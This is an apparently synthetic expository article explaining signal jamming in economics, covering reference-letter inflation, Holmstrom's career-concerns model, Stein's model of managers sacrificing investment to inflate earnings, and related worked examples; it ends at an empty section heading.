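# Signal jamming: why manipulation persists when observers expect it

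## What signal jamming is

Signal jamming occurs when someone secretly spends effort or money to manipulate a result that other people use to judge something they cannot see directly, and those people expect the manipulation. Economists first developed the idea for managers whose pay depends on how able they look, then applied it to companies facing competitors or the stock market. In the standard models, the manipulation continues even though it fools nobody, because observers work out how much to expect and subtract that amount.

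Academic letters of reference are a familiar case. American letters were once fairly frank. In *Some Historical Perspectives on Reference Inflation*, an essay for the American Association of University Professors, the historian Peter Stearns quotes letters from the 1930s, including one whose writer remarked that a teacher's pupils never excel. By 1966, when the psychologist George Siskind studied references for medical interns, only 6 percent contained any specific criticism and 87 percent were resoundingly positive. A separate count found that 7 percent of letters for college applicants rated the applicant average or below. That figure is low partly because stronger students are more likely to ask for letters, but Stearns still calls it a statistical improbability.

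The people who read these letters know all this. Stearns cites Andrew Flagel, a senior admissions official at Brandeis University, as saying that anything less than a superlative letter from a college counselor can now be read as a warning. Mild criticism that did no harm in the 1970s could ruin a candidate's chances twenty years later, because every rival's letter had none. So a writer who decides to be honest mostly hurts the student. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Evaluation and the Academy*, Henry Rosovsky and Matthew Hartley also say that individual professors find it hard to avoid inflated language once it is the norm. One professor they quote compared it to an arms race, in which lavish praise from Michigan obliges U.C.L.A. to keep up.

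The case has nearly all the parts of a signal-jamming model. The student's ability is the *type*, the unknown quality the reader wants to learn about. The letter is the *signal*. Its warmth depends on the student's type, on how much the writer exaggerates, and on chance, such as whether the writer happened to see the student's best work. The exaggeration is the *manipulation*. It raises the signal without raising the type, and the writer gives up something to do it, if only time, comfort and a little credibility. The reader cannot measure the exaggeration in any single letter but has a belief, called the *conjecture*, about how much a typical letter contains. The *discount* is the amount the reader takes off the praise because of that belief.

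The *distortion* is the gap between the letter the writer sends and the letter the same writer would send if nothing depended on it. *Waste* is the part of the cost of manipulation that brings no offsetting benefit to anyone. A manager who works late to look talented distorts the signal, but the firm still gets the extra work, so the cost is not all waste. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, points to models of schooling in which hard work for grades adds nothing to what students can later produce, so all of the effort is waste. Exaggeration in letters is also nearly all waste.

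### How a reader combines a letter with what they already believe

A sensible reader does not start from nothing. Before opening the letter, they have some idea of what applicants to this program are usually like. They then read the letter, take off the exaggeration they expect, and ask whether what remains is better or worse than the usual applicant. If it is better, they raise their estimate, though by less than the full difference, because part of the difference may be luck. With the warmth of a letter expressed as a number, the rule is:

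estimate = prior mean + signal weight × (signal − expected manipulation − prior mean)

The prior mean is the average type the reader expected before seeing the letter. The manipulation the reader expects is called the conjecture, and subtracting it is called the discount. The signal weight, a number between zero and one, is how much the estimate rises when the signal rises by one unit.

For example, suppose the average applicant is a 60, writers usually add 20 points of exaggeration, and the signal weight is one half. If a letter reads like a 90, the reader subtracts 20 and gets 70, which is 10 points above average. Half of those 10 points count, so the estimate is 65. If the same writer had described the same student without exaggerating, the letter would read like a 70. The reader can't tell that this letter is honest, so they would still subtract 20, get 50, and estimate the student at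 55, which is 10 points lower than with the exaggerated letter.

The weight a reader should give a letter depends on how much applicants differ from each other compared with how much luck there is in letters. In the simplest case, it equals the variance of type divided by the sum of the variances of type and chance (variance is the usual statistical measure of spread). If the two variances are equal, the weight is one half. If type has a standard deviation of 20 points and chance has one of 10, the weight rises to 0.8, because an unusually warm letter then probably comes from an unusually good student. If the two figures are swapped, the weight falls to 0.2. Applicants are then much alike and letters are erratic, so an unusually warm letter is probably luck, and the reader's estimate should stay near the average.

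The weight also falls as the reader learns more. With equal variances, the first letter gets a weight of one half, a second independent letter one third and a third letter one quarter, because each letter leaves less to learn about the student. This changes if the type itself moves over time. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) considers investors who try to work out a company's lasting earnings from its reported ones. The weight on the latest report is close to one when lasting earnings shift a lot from year to year, because old reports become less informative, and close to zero when most of the movement is temporary.

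The formula is exact under Holmstrom's assumptions for managers, which are that type, manipulation and chance add together, and that type and chance are independent and follow normal distributions (the bell curve). The reader must also know how much manipulation to subtract. If every writer adds the same 20 points, subtracting 20 removes the exaggeration and the reader loses no information.

Real letters are less informative than that. Once writers use superlatives for good students, they have no stronger praise for excellent ones. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences report calls this compression at the top. Readers can't correct for it by discounting the praise, because two different students now have the same letter. Writers also differ in how much they exaggerate. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) analyzed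 6,400 letters for more than 2,200 graduates in economics and finance, and found that letters for candidates in macroeconomics and finance were shorter and significantly less positive. If that is because writers in those fields exaggerate less, a reader who applies the same discount to every letter will underrate their students.

Even so, readers still use letters. *Do Program Directors of Anesthesiology Residency Programs Interpret Narrative Letters of Recommendation* cites a 2021 survey in which 78.6 percent of program directors in that specialty counted letters among the factors in deciding whom to interview, although such letters are overwhelmingly positive. The signal weight in the formula is therefore well above zero. If readers ignored the signal, nobody would have a reason to manipulate it.

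### Equilibrium

So far the 20 points of exaggeration have been an assumption. Economists derive the number by looking for an *equilibrium*, a state in which each side's choice is best given the other's and both sides' expectations are correct. Here, that means no writer would do better by exaggerating more or less, given the discount readers apply, and readers expect the amount of exaggeration that writers put in.

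Two situations would not be equilibria. In the first, all writers are frank and readers take every letter at face value. A writer could then raise readers' estimate of a student by 5 points by adding 10 points of praise, and at least some would do it. In the second, readers suspect 40 points of added praise when writers are adding only 20. Readers would then underrate every applicant, and would presumably notice when the people they admitted kept turning out better than expected.

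Observers can correctly infer how much manipulation occurs without seeing it. The employers in Holmstrom's model never see how hard a manager works, but they know how burdensome effort is for the manager and how much it earns, so they can calculate how much effort is worthwhile. Readers of reference letters can judge the amount of manipulation more easily, since many of them write letters too.

Reference letters do not fit the equilibrium story perfectly. If nothing else changes, the simplest version gives a steady level of exaggeration, but reference inflation has climbed for more than fifty years, so something else must have changed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences report emphasizes the fear of legal action after a 1974 law gave American students access to their files. In the AAUP essay, Stearns objects that the inflation was already under way by then, and points instead to competition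 for college places and to professors who came to see themselves more as mentors than as judges. Stearns seems to be right about the dates. But the dispute is mostly about how inflation started and why it grew, while signal jamming is meant to explain why it persists once everyone knows about it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea began as an optimistic argument about managers. Large companies belong to scattered shareholders who have little reason to watch the people in charge, so economists had long asked what stops those people from slacking. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, answered that the job market does. Employers judge a manager's talent by past successes and failures and set future wages accordingly, so a manager who slacks now earns less later. Fama gave conditions under which the lost wages fully offset the gain from slacking. Talent must be uncertain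 and liable to change, employers must use the evidence rationally, and the effect on future wages must be large enough. Fama conceded that stating the last condition so generally assumes the result, then constructed examples in which it holds.

Bengt Holmstrom turned this into a formal model in April 1982. In the model, effort plays the same role as exaggeration in letters, because it raises output, which employers use to judge talent. Holmstrom found that Fama's conclusion was correct only under narrow assumptions. He wrote the paper for a volume honouring the rector of a Helsinki business school, but the volume never came out. Other economists cited the paper for years before a journal editor, Patrick Bolton, suggested publishing it. It appeared almost unchanged in 1999.

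By then the idea had a name, from Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*. In that paper, a newcomer to a market looks at its current profit to decide whether to stay, and the established firm preys on it to "jam" that inference. Some later writers use the name more narrowly. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Signalling*, reserves it for costly action by an informed player that keeps information from coming out. Holmstrom and Stein use it more broadly, for models in which someone takes a hidden action to sway what observers conclude. Inflated letters are signal jamming in this broader sense.

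Stein applied the idea to the stock market in 1989, in reply to an argument that many economists found convincing. Managers often complained that shareholder pressure made them boost this year's earnings at the expense of the company's future. The economist Michael Jensen and others doubted this. They reasoned that investors are unlikely to be fooled by inflated earnings year after year, so a manager who sacrifices good investments to produce them will only lower the share price. Stein agreed that investors see through the inflation but argued that managers would inflate earnings anyway.

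Jensen's reasoning is hard to dismiss, and it applies equally to letters. In the example above, readers give the average applicant a 60 whether every writer adds 20 points and readers subtract 20, or every writer is honest and readers subtract nothing. As a group, the writers gain nothing from the inflation. If the manipulation fools nobody, why does anyone keep putting effort into it?

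## Why a correct discount leaves the incentive in place

Readers base their discount on what they expect of writers in general, so a single writer can't reduce it by being honest. The same is true of anyone whose reward depends on how good they look to people who expect some manipulation. A short model shows how much manipulation to expect and why it continues even when observers correct for it.

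### The model with one period

Economists call the person or company under judgment the agent. The agent's signal is a sum:

signal = type + b + noise

The amount of manipulation is b. Observers estimate the type by the same rule as readers of letters, where c is the conjecture and w is the signal weight. The agent earns R for each point of the estimate. Manipulation costs the agent k·b²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

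Suppose types average 50 with a variance of 100, and noise has a variance of 25. The weight is then 100/125, or 0.8. Let R be 1 and k be 0.1. The signal averages 50 + b, so the agent can expect:

payoff = R × [50 + w × (b − c)] − k·b²/2

One more unit of manipulation earns R × w, which is 0.8, and costs k × b. It pays to keep adding until the two are equal:

b = R × w / k = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

The conjecture c does not appear in this condition because it lowers the payoff by R × w × c whatever the agent does. Similarly, a shopkeeper's rent affects how much money the shopkeeper has, but not whether opening on Sundays is worthwhile.

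Observers who know R, w and k can calculate this too, so they expect manipulation of 8 and subtract it. Their estimate averages 50, which is correct, but the agent has spent 3.2 on manipulation and is left with 46.8. If the agent abstains while observers still subtract 8, it saves the 3.2, but their estimate falls by 6.4 and the agent ends up with 43.6. Naive observers, who subtract nothing, would leave a manipulating agent with 53.2. An agent that could prove it had abstained would get 50. The table gives the expected payoffs for these and other combinations.

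| Manipulation chosen | Observers expect 0 | Observers expect 8 | Observers expect 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 43.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 52.4 | 46.0 | 39.6 |
| 8 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 40.4 |
| 12 | 52.4 | 46.0 | 39.6 |

The best choice is 8 in every column. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) derives the same condition for a manager who works in one period and collects the reward in the next. That manager does not know their own talent, but knowing it would not change the incentive here. An agent that knows its type is 70 expects a better estimate than one that knows it is 40, but both gain 0.8 from the next unit of manipulation.

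### Changing the discount and changing the weight

Observers cannot reduce manipulation by subtracting more. If they double the discount to 16, the agent still chooses 8 and its payoff drops to 40.4. The observers now underestimate agents, putting them at 43.6 on average when the true average is 50.

Halving the weight to 0.4 does change behavior, because each unit of manipulation then earns half as much. The agent chooses 4, the cost falls from 3.2 to 0.8, and the agent's equilibrium payoff rises to 49.2. Similarly, an admissions officer can give letter writers a reason to tone down their praise by relying more on exam results, but not by subtracting another ten points from every glowing letter.

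A lower weight makes observers' estimates less accurate, though. If the weight is 0.4 because the signal is noisier (a noise variance of 150 gives this weight), the average squared error rises from 20 to 60. Observers with the original, more precise signal could also choose to weight it at only 0.4. That would cut manipulation to 4 as well, with an average squared error of 40. But this choice is hard to stick to, because the agent has already done its manipulating by the time the signal arrives, and the most accurate estimate then gives the signal its full weight of 0.8. An agent that expects observers to use 0.8 will go back to manipulating by 8. To keep the weight at 0.4, observers therefore need *commitment*, the power to fix a rule in advance and keep to it when another response would later be better.

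### What the argument depends on

The incentive exists only if the reward rises with the signal. If R is zero, as for someone on a fixed salary with no prospects to protect, b is zero too. It is also zero when observers already know the type and so give the signal no weight. Rewards can also come in steps, as when a school reports exams only as pass or fail, a case Dewatripont and colleagues consider. A student sure of passing gains nothing from another mark, while a student near the line may gain a lot, so one formula no longer covers both.

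For the incentive to persist, the manipulation also has to be hidden. If observers could see b, they would subtract it exactly, the payoff would be 50 − 0.05·b², and the agent would choose zero. Stein calls the equivalent assumption about companies crucial. Outsiders can easily identify spending on a new factory, but they can't easily separate extra spending on looking after clients from ordinary operating costs. Partial visibility reduces manipulation proportionally. If an audit reveals the exact amount of manipulation half the time, each unit earns the agent 0.4 on average and the agent chooses 4. The audit reduces manipulation as much as halving the weight would, without making observers less accurate.

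Manipulation also requires that the first unit cost less than it earns. In the example it costs 0.05 and earns 0.8. If each unit also carried a flat charge, such as a risk of punishment, a charge of 0.5 would reduce b to 3, and a charge of 0.8 or more would stop manipulation. A one-off setup cost above 3.2 would also stop it, because the agent gains only 3.2 by choosing 8 over 0, whatever the discount. In Stein's model the early units cost almost nothing, because the manager first gives up investments that were barely worth making.

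Finally, the agent must be unable to prove that it did not manipulate. An agent with proof would show it, since 50 is better than 46.8. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) summarizes the classic argument that those with the best evidence show it, which makes silence look worse, so those with the next best evidence show theirs too. If every agent could prove how much it had manipulated, observers would treat silence as an admission, and manipulation would no longer benefit the agent.

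However, the proof has to cover the manipulation itself. In an example from the same paper, an agent chooses between a project that always yields 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. The agent's reward is the observer's estimate of the result. Sometimes the agent gets evidence of the result, which it can show or hide, but it can never show which project it chose. If the observer expects the safe project, the agent does better by gambling, because it can show a 6 and hide a 0. When it shows nothing, the observer assumes it has no evidence and still estimates 4. The observer anticipates the gamble, but when the agent gets evidence no more than half the time, the only equilibrium is for it to gamble, with an average payoff of 3 instead of 4.

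The first equation also assumes that type and manipulation add together, so the amount of manipulation does not affect how much the signal reveals. Without this assumption, the observer's conjecture can affect the incentive to manipulate. Gan and Li (2025), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, describe workers whose effort makes more difference if they are able. For example, suppose half of all workers are able. Without effort, every project has a 20 percent chance of success. With effort, the chance is 80 percent for able workers and 40 percent for the rest. Employers who expect no effort learn nothing from a success, so a worker cannot improve their reputation by trying. Employers who expect effort put the chance that a worker is able at two thirds after a success and one quarter after a failure, which makes effort worthwhile if it is not too burdensome. Both situations can be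 equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what employers expect.

If agents differ in k, a single discount no longer fits them all, but each still has a reason to manipulate.

### The objection that nobody would bother

Stein states the objection to signal jamming this way: "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying." The wording is Stein's, and the view that Stein attributes to Jensen (1986) is a little milder. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, a closely related text from 1987, Jensen accepts that some managers sacrifice the future for the present, but blames pay schemes that reward accounting earnings, managers who own little stock, and managers who misunderstand what determines share prices. This implies that a manager who understands the market and cares about the share price would have no reason to sacrifice the future.

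When the agent chooses b, c is fixed, because observers can't see the choice and so can't respond to it. The objection holds only if c equals b whatever the agent chooses, which would make the payoff 50 − 0.05·b² and the best choice zero. In the model, c equals b only in equilibrium.

Jensen also had evidence that investors look beyond current earnings. Start-ups with little or no profit could still sell shares, and share prices rose when companies announced more spending on research. This is good evidence that investors are not easily fooled, but Stein's model assumes that too. More direct evidence about managers comes from a study of 324 firms by economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. It found that companies with growing institutional ownership did not cut research spending, although fund managers under pressure for quarterly returns supposedly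 push them to. Still, accounts list research separately from other costs, as Stein points out, so cuts to research are among the harder ones to hide.

The two views also suggest different remedies. The view that managers own too little stock suggests giving them more. In the model, the effect of giving them more stock depends on when they sell it. Stock that a manager will sell soon raises R, the reward for a good estimate, and doubling R raises b to 16 and its cost to 12.8. Stock that a manager keeps permanently pays according to what the company really earns, which manipulation does not improve.

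Jensen later became much more critical of managers. Jensen (2004), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, describes earnings management as almost universal and argues that paying executives in stock makes matters worse when shares are overpriced. The mechanism differs from Stein's because managers in the 2004 paper mislead investors to prop up a price that is already too high, and for a while they succeed. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, notes that Jensen's earlier papers on companies had all assumed efficient markets, and disputes the common claim that Jensen recanted. Jensen seems to have changed his position on how common manipulation is without adopting the argument that it survives when nobody is fooled.

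### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated dealings

Stein compares the managers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed. The agent ranks its four outcomes in exactly the same order as a prisoner does, from best to worst: manipulating while trusted (53.2), being honest while trusted (50), manipulating under a discount (46.8) and being honest under a discount (43.6).

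Unlike a prisoner, who gains by betraying a silent partner, the observer gains nothing by discounting an honest agent. Doing so raises the average squared error of the estimate from 20 to about 61. The observer wants the conjecture to be right, and is equally accurate whether the agent adds 0 and the observer expects 0, or the agent adds 8 and the observer expects 8. The agent bears the whole loss, and would give up as much as 3.2 to be able to commit itself to honesty.

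Two patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by cooperating until one of them cheats. A similar strategy might deter manipulation here. Suppose the agent gets a new type each period and can manipulate by only 0 or 8. Observers expect honesty until a signal exceeds 72, then expect manipulation of 8 forever. A manipulating agent's signal exceeds 72 in about 10.5 percent of periods. If the agent values each period at least 95 percent as much as the one before, the threat of losing the observers' trust keeps it honest, with an average payoff of up to about 49. The payoff falls short of 50 because an honest agent's signal also exceeds 72 by chance, about once in 40 periods.

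So this arrangement can work, but it is fragile. If the agent can choose any amount of manipulation, the first unit still earns 0.8 and raises the chance of crossing the limit of 72 by only half a percentage point. However patient the agent is, that limit won't deter it.

More frequent dealings can make honesty even harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, study a long-lived player who is tempted to cheat a series of short-lived players. The short-lived players see only a noisy signal of the long-lived player's action. As the periods get shorter, each signal contains less information, and any test that catches enough cheats also punishes too many honest players. If cheating shifts only the average of a normally distributed signal, as manipulation does in the model above, repetition in the limit achieves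 nothing beyond the one-period outcome. This result can change if cheating also makes the signal slightly more variable. Observers in a signal-jamming model face the same difficulty in telling manipulation from luck, although they care only about the type, while the short-lived players lose directly from cheating.

In *Reputation in Continuous-Time Games*, Faingold and Sannikov (2011) reach the same negative result for games in continuous time where everyone knows the long-lived player is strategic. If the others think the player might instead be someone who behaves in a fixed way regardless of advantage, the player has a reputation to protect, and behavior can differ from the one-period outcome.

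Patience does not always help either. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models an agent who knows its own type and can secretly boost its measured performance while a principal, such as a venture capitalist, decides whether to end the relationship. As both sides become extremely patient, the principal learns nothing useful from the signal.

Repeated dealings do reduce manipulation when the type stays the same, because the signal weight shrinks with each new signal. In the running example, it falls from 0.8 for the first signal to 0.44 for the second and about 0.1 for the tenth. An agent who cares only about the next estimate would cut its manipulation from 8 to 4.4, and to about 1 by the tenth signal. Holmstrom finds the same pattern in managers, whose effort fades toward zero as employers become sure of their ability.

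## Career concerns: working to look able

The agent in the last example spent 3.2 on manipulation that produced nothing. People who want to look talented at work often work harder instead. The managers in Holmstrom's model do this because they have the same incentive as the agent, but their employers get some output from the extra work.

### Holmstrom's model

A manager's output each year is a sum:

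output = ability + effort + noise

The manager's ability is the type, output is the signal, and effort plays the role of manipulation. Nobody, including the manager, knows how able the manager is. Employers see output but not effort, and they can't tie pay to output by contract. Because they compete for managers, each year's wage, paid in advance, equals the output they expect that year.

A manager who already has the year's wage gains nothing this year by working, so, as Holmstrom notes, a manager in a one-year job would have no incentive to work. In a longer job, the manager works to raise next year's wage, which depends on how able the manager looks by then.

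Suppose the manager works for two years, with the figures from the running example. In the second year there is no later wage to influence, so effort is zero and the wage equals the employers' estimate of ability. In the first year the incentive is the same as before, so the manager chooses an effort of 8. Employers expect this, so they pay 58, the average ability of 50 plus 8. When they see the output, they subtract 8 before judging ability.

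Employers are right on average, yet the manager is, in Holmstrom's words, "trapped in supplying the equilibrium level that is expected of him." A manager who takes the first wage of 58 and then does nothing saves 3.2 in effort but loses 6.4 from the second wage, just like an agent who abstains from manipulation.

The trap benefits the manager, though. Two years' wages average 108, or 104.8 after the cost of effort. If employers could see effort but still couldn't put it in a contract, they would subtract what they saw, so the manager would make no effort and earn 100. Hiding effort is therefore worth 4.8 here, although it was a problem when manipulation produced nothing. The efficient effort is 10, where the last unit costs as much as it produces, and the gain would be 5.

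### When ability stays the same

In a longer career, this year's output affects every later wage. If ability never changes, the first year's output moves the second wage by 0.8, the third by 0.44, the fourth by 0.31, and so on. The manager adds up these effects, giving less weight to later years. Let β be what a unit of next year's pay is worth to the manager this year. The table shows the running example with β = 0.95 and a career that goes on indefinitely.

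| Year | Later pay earned by one more unit of effort | Effort | Output from effort minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.69 | 26.9 | −9.3 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 20.3 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 17.0 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 5.8 | 4.1 |

In Holmstrom's first main result, effort falls every year and approaches zero. At the start, employers know little about the manager's ability and the career ahead is long, so the manager works far more than is efficient. In the first two years of this example, the effort costs more than it produces.

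### When ability changes

Effort persists if ability keeps changing, as it might when an industry changes or skills go out of date. In Holmstrom's model, ability changes by a random amount each year. Employers therefore never learn it completely, so the signal weight settles above zero.

Let μ be the share of the old estimate that employers keep when they form a new one, so that the signal weight is 1 − μ. In the long run μ depends only on r, the variance of the yearly drift divided by the variance of the noise:

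μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r)

If the two variances are equal, r is 1 and μ is about 0.38. One more unit of effort then raises next year's wage by 0.62. The year after, 38 percent of that increase remains, so the wage is 0.24 higher, then 0.09, and so on. These increases add up to exactly 1, so the manager eventually receives one unit of pay for each extra unit of output. A manager who doesn't mind waiting therefore works as hard as an owner would, and Fama's claim that the job market disciplines managers holds in this case.

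Most people do mind waiting. The manager works until the cost of one more unit of effort, its marginal cost, equals the present value of all those raises:

marginal cost = β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

With β = 0.95 and μ = 0.38, the marginal cost of effort is about 0.92. The efficient level is 1, so effort is 9.2 instead of 10 and the loss is tiny. Holmstrom proves that long-run effort in this model never exceeds the efficient level. It comes closer when managers are more patient, ability drifts more, and output is less noisy. If the drift has only a hundredth of the variance of the noise, μ rises to 0.90 and the marginal cost falls to 0.64, because employers take so long to recognize an improvement that much of the reward comes years later.

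Newcomers may still overwork, because employers usually know less about them than about established managers. If the variance of a newcomer's ability is 100, and noise and drift each have a variance of 25, one more unit of effort earns 1.16 in the first year, 0.96 in the second and about 0.92 after that. So the overwork lasts one year, compared with eight when ability was fixed.

Holmstrom thought this fitted everyday experience and cited a study by Medoff and Abraham, which suggested that younger workers were more productive than older ones in the same job categories, though Holmstrom did not find the evidence overwhelming. The comparison also depends on people in the same job being about equally able. If employers promote the best, the older workers who remain may be less able. Laboratory experiments can avoid this problem by assigning ability at random.

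The near-efficient result also depends on ability and effort adding together. If they multiply instead, managers who seem able work too hard and those who seem less able don't work hard enough.

### When the effort is useful and when it is waste

The two-year manager and the manipulating agent both spend 3.2, but only the manager produces anything, so the manager's effort results in a gain of 4.8 and the agent's in a loss of 3.2. The students in Holmstrom's schooling example are like the manipulating agent because they work only for grades. Stein's managers, who give up good investments to raise current earnings, are closer to these students than to Holmstrom's managers.

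Signal jamming is therefore useful when people would otherwise do too little of something valuable and the incentive doesn't push them too far past the efficient amount. The managers in the table meet the first condition from the start, but the second only from the third year.

Many jobs allow both real work and cosmetic work. The Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2018) describes an agent who can raise measured output through either the main task or manipulation, when the employer values only the main task. Suppose each activity has the same cost as effort in the running example. With a weight of 0.8 on measured output, the agent does 8 of each. The main task yields 4.8 after its cost, but manipulation costs 3.2, leaving a net gain of 1.6. Cutting the weight to 0.4 reduces each activity to 4 and raises the net gain to 2.4. If manipulation were impossible, the same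 cut would reduce the gain from 4.8 to 3.2. So whether employers should rely less on a measure depends on how much of the effort that raises it is real work.

Holmström uses the example of Wells Fargo, whose branch managers had strong incentives to sell customers more products. For years this was very profitable, but as the sales goals got tighter, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. Unlike manipulation in a signal-jamming model, the sham accounts fooled people for a while, but the same target had rewarded both real and fake sales.

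Manipulation that only changes appearances can be beneficial. *Promotion Signaling and Signal Jamming* (Chen, Waldman and Yin, 2026) studies companies that give managerial titles to people in routine jobs. When a company genuinely promotes a worker, rival employers infer that the worker is able and try to poach them. This discourages companies from promoting people who would be better used as managers. If everyone has an impressive title, rivals must pay for an interview to find out who really manages, and they bid less. Companies then assign people to jobs more efficiently, and workers enjoy the titles.

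The result can reverse when young workers must decide whether to invest in skills. The large raise that comes with a promotion encourages them to invest, but inflated titles shrink that raise. If the skills are productive enough, title inflation makes both the economy and the workers worse off, yet Chen and colleagues find that it can persist. The test therefore has to include how people would have responded to an honest signal, which discouraged useful promotions in the first version and also encouraged useful training in the second.

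### What happens when employers know more

Better information about a worker can either raise or lower effort. In the two-year example, suppose employers learn about some of the luck that affected output, which halves the variance of the remaining noise. The signal weight rises from 0.8 to 0.89 and effort from 8 to 8.9. If they instead get a separate test of ability, as noisy as the original output, they have less to learn from output, so its weight drops to 0.44 and effort falls to 4.4.

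Dewatripont and colleagues give a general rule for these cases. Extra evidence strengthens the incentive if, for a given output, more effort tends to make that evidence suggest higher ability. When a manager reaches a certain output through hard work, ability and luck contributed less to it. Evidence about luck will then tend to show bad luck, which makes the manager look more able, while a test of ability will tend to come out low, which makes the manager look less able.

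In one example, extra information leads people to work less than they would like. A worker enjoys operating a machine up to a point, and the employer can see only the machine's condition afterward. Good condition suggests a skilled operator, but it may also mean the machine had little use. The worker therefore uses the machine less in order to look skilled.

They also show that less detailed results sometimes increase effort. Suppose a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and the student doesn't know which. Studying adds 1 to the grade, but the student will study only if it raises employers' estimate of their talent by more than 0.5 on average. If the school reports exact grades and employers expect no studying, studying helps only a student of talent 0, who is then taken for a 1. The expected gain is one third, so the student doesn't study. Now suppose the school reports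 only whether the grade is at least 1, and employers expect everyone to study. Everyone passes, and employers estimate each student's talent at the average of 2. A student who doesn't study has a one-third chance of failing and being taken for a 0, an expected loss of two thirds, so the student studies. This result depends on the gap between 1 and 5. For smoother distributions such as the normal, Dewatripont and colleagues find that exact grades produce at least as much effort.

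Employers can also learn about a worker's talent from colleagues' output, since people hired and trained together are often similarly talented. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) adds this to Holmstrom's model. Suppose the running example's figures apply to each of two workers, whose talents have a correlation of 0.5. Each worker's effort is 8 if employers see only that worker's output, but falls to 7.6 if they see both outputs, because the colleague's result works like the separate test of ability.

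A company that controls the ratings can do better than either. In this example, its best confidential rating is the worker's own output minus about a sixth of the colleague's, which raises effort to 8.2. If output were noisier than talent, the best rating would instead reward the worker for a colleague's success. Public ratings limit what the company can do, because employers can combine everyone's ratings. For two identical workers, the best public rating reveals both outputs.

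Yildirim concludes that companies prefer confidential ratings and workers prefer public ones. He links this to the roughly 60 percent of American private-sector workers who say their employers ban or discourage talk about pay. The workers' preference depends on assuming that their first wage is fixed, so that extra effort benefits only the company. If employers competed for workers and paid for expected effort in advance, as in Holmstrom's model, the workers in this example would also prefer the confidential rating.

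### When employers judge decisions

Career concerns are less helpful when the job is to make decisions. In another example from Holmstrom's paper, a manager has a 50 percent chance of being talented and considers a project that will either gain or lose one unit. An untalented manager succeeds half the time. A talented one succeeds with a probability that varies between projects from 0 to 1, and only the manager sees it. The company wants the manager to invest whenever this probability is above one half.

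If employers expect this, they assume that a talented manager who invests succeeds 75 percent of the time on average. They therefore put the chance that a manager is talented at 60 percent after a success and 33 percent after a failure. But a manager whose project is barely worthwhile succeeds only half the time. Investing would lower the employers' estimate to about 47 percent on average, while not investing leaves it at 50, so that manager turns the project down. Employers then expect the projects that go ahead to be better, which means a failure lowers their estimate further, and managers with slightly better projects turn them down too. In the only equilibrium, nobody invests.

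Seeing more of what the decision-maker does can also make decisions worse. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes information about a decision's results from information about the decision itself. In a concrete version of Prat's example, an adviser tells a client whether to buy a stock. Half of all stocks are winners, and half of advisers are good. A good adviser always recognizes a winner but can only guess when the stock is a dud. A bad adviser always guesses. An adviser who thinks the stock is a winner is therefore more likely to be good, even before anyone knows how the stock will do.

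If the client learns only whether the advice was right, the adviser does best by being honest and is right five times out of eight. If the client also sees the advice, saying "buy" always makes the adviser look at least as able as saying "don't buy." When the stock turns out to be a winner, a client who expects honesty puts the chance that the adviser is good at two thirds after "buy" and at zero after "don't buy." When it is a dud, the chance is one half either way. So an adviser who thinks the stock is a dud will recommend it anyway. The client expects this and so learns nothing about the adviser's ability, but the advice is now right only half the time.

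This problem disappears if good advisers are also good enough at recognizing duds. In Prat's example, they need to recognize at least three quarters of them. Seeing the advice then does no harm and helps the client judge the adviser. When seeing the advice would do harm, the client would have to commit in advance not to look, which is difficult because looking is always useful once the advice has been given.

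The risk that events will prove them wrong deters advisers from conforming, so Prat argues that governments and companies should reveal decisions only when people can also see the results. Sweden's freedom of information law partly follows this pattern, since citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government carries it out. Prat also cites a 1992 comparison in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though the pension funds' professional investors discussed strategy with the managers, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

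## Managers who give up investment to raise current earnings

Managers of listed companies have much the same reason to raise earnings as Holmstrom's managers have to raise output. In Stein's model, though, they do it by giving up investments that would have earned more later.

### Borrowing from next year

Each year, a company in the model reports:

earnings = lasting part + passing part + b − c(last year's b)

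The lasting part is the type, which drifts by a random amount each year. The passing part is luck that doesn't carry over, such as a cold winter for a company that sells heating oil. Nobody, including the managers, sees the two parts separately.

Stein describes the manipulation, b, as borrowing from next year's earnings, though it doesn't require a lender. Suppose a company skips training that would cost $1 million now and bring in $1.2 million next year. This year's earnings rise by $1 million and next year's fall by $1.2 million, as if the company had borrowed at 20 percent. Cutting down a forest before it is fully grown has the same effect.

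The function c(b) is the amount by which next year's earnings fall (in the one-period model, c stood for the conjecture). Managers first drop the investments that were barely worth making, which yield r, the return investors require, so the first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r dollars next year. Each further dollar costs more because managers have to drop a better investment to get it.

Investors can't see b, but they know how much to expect. To estimate what the company would have earned without manipulation, they subtract the borrowing they expect this year and add back the expected repayment of last year's. Because the repayment is always larger than the borrowing, a company that inflates its earnings every year reports lower earnings on average than it would if it never did.

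### How much managers borrow

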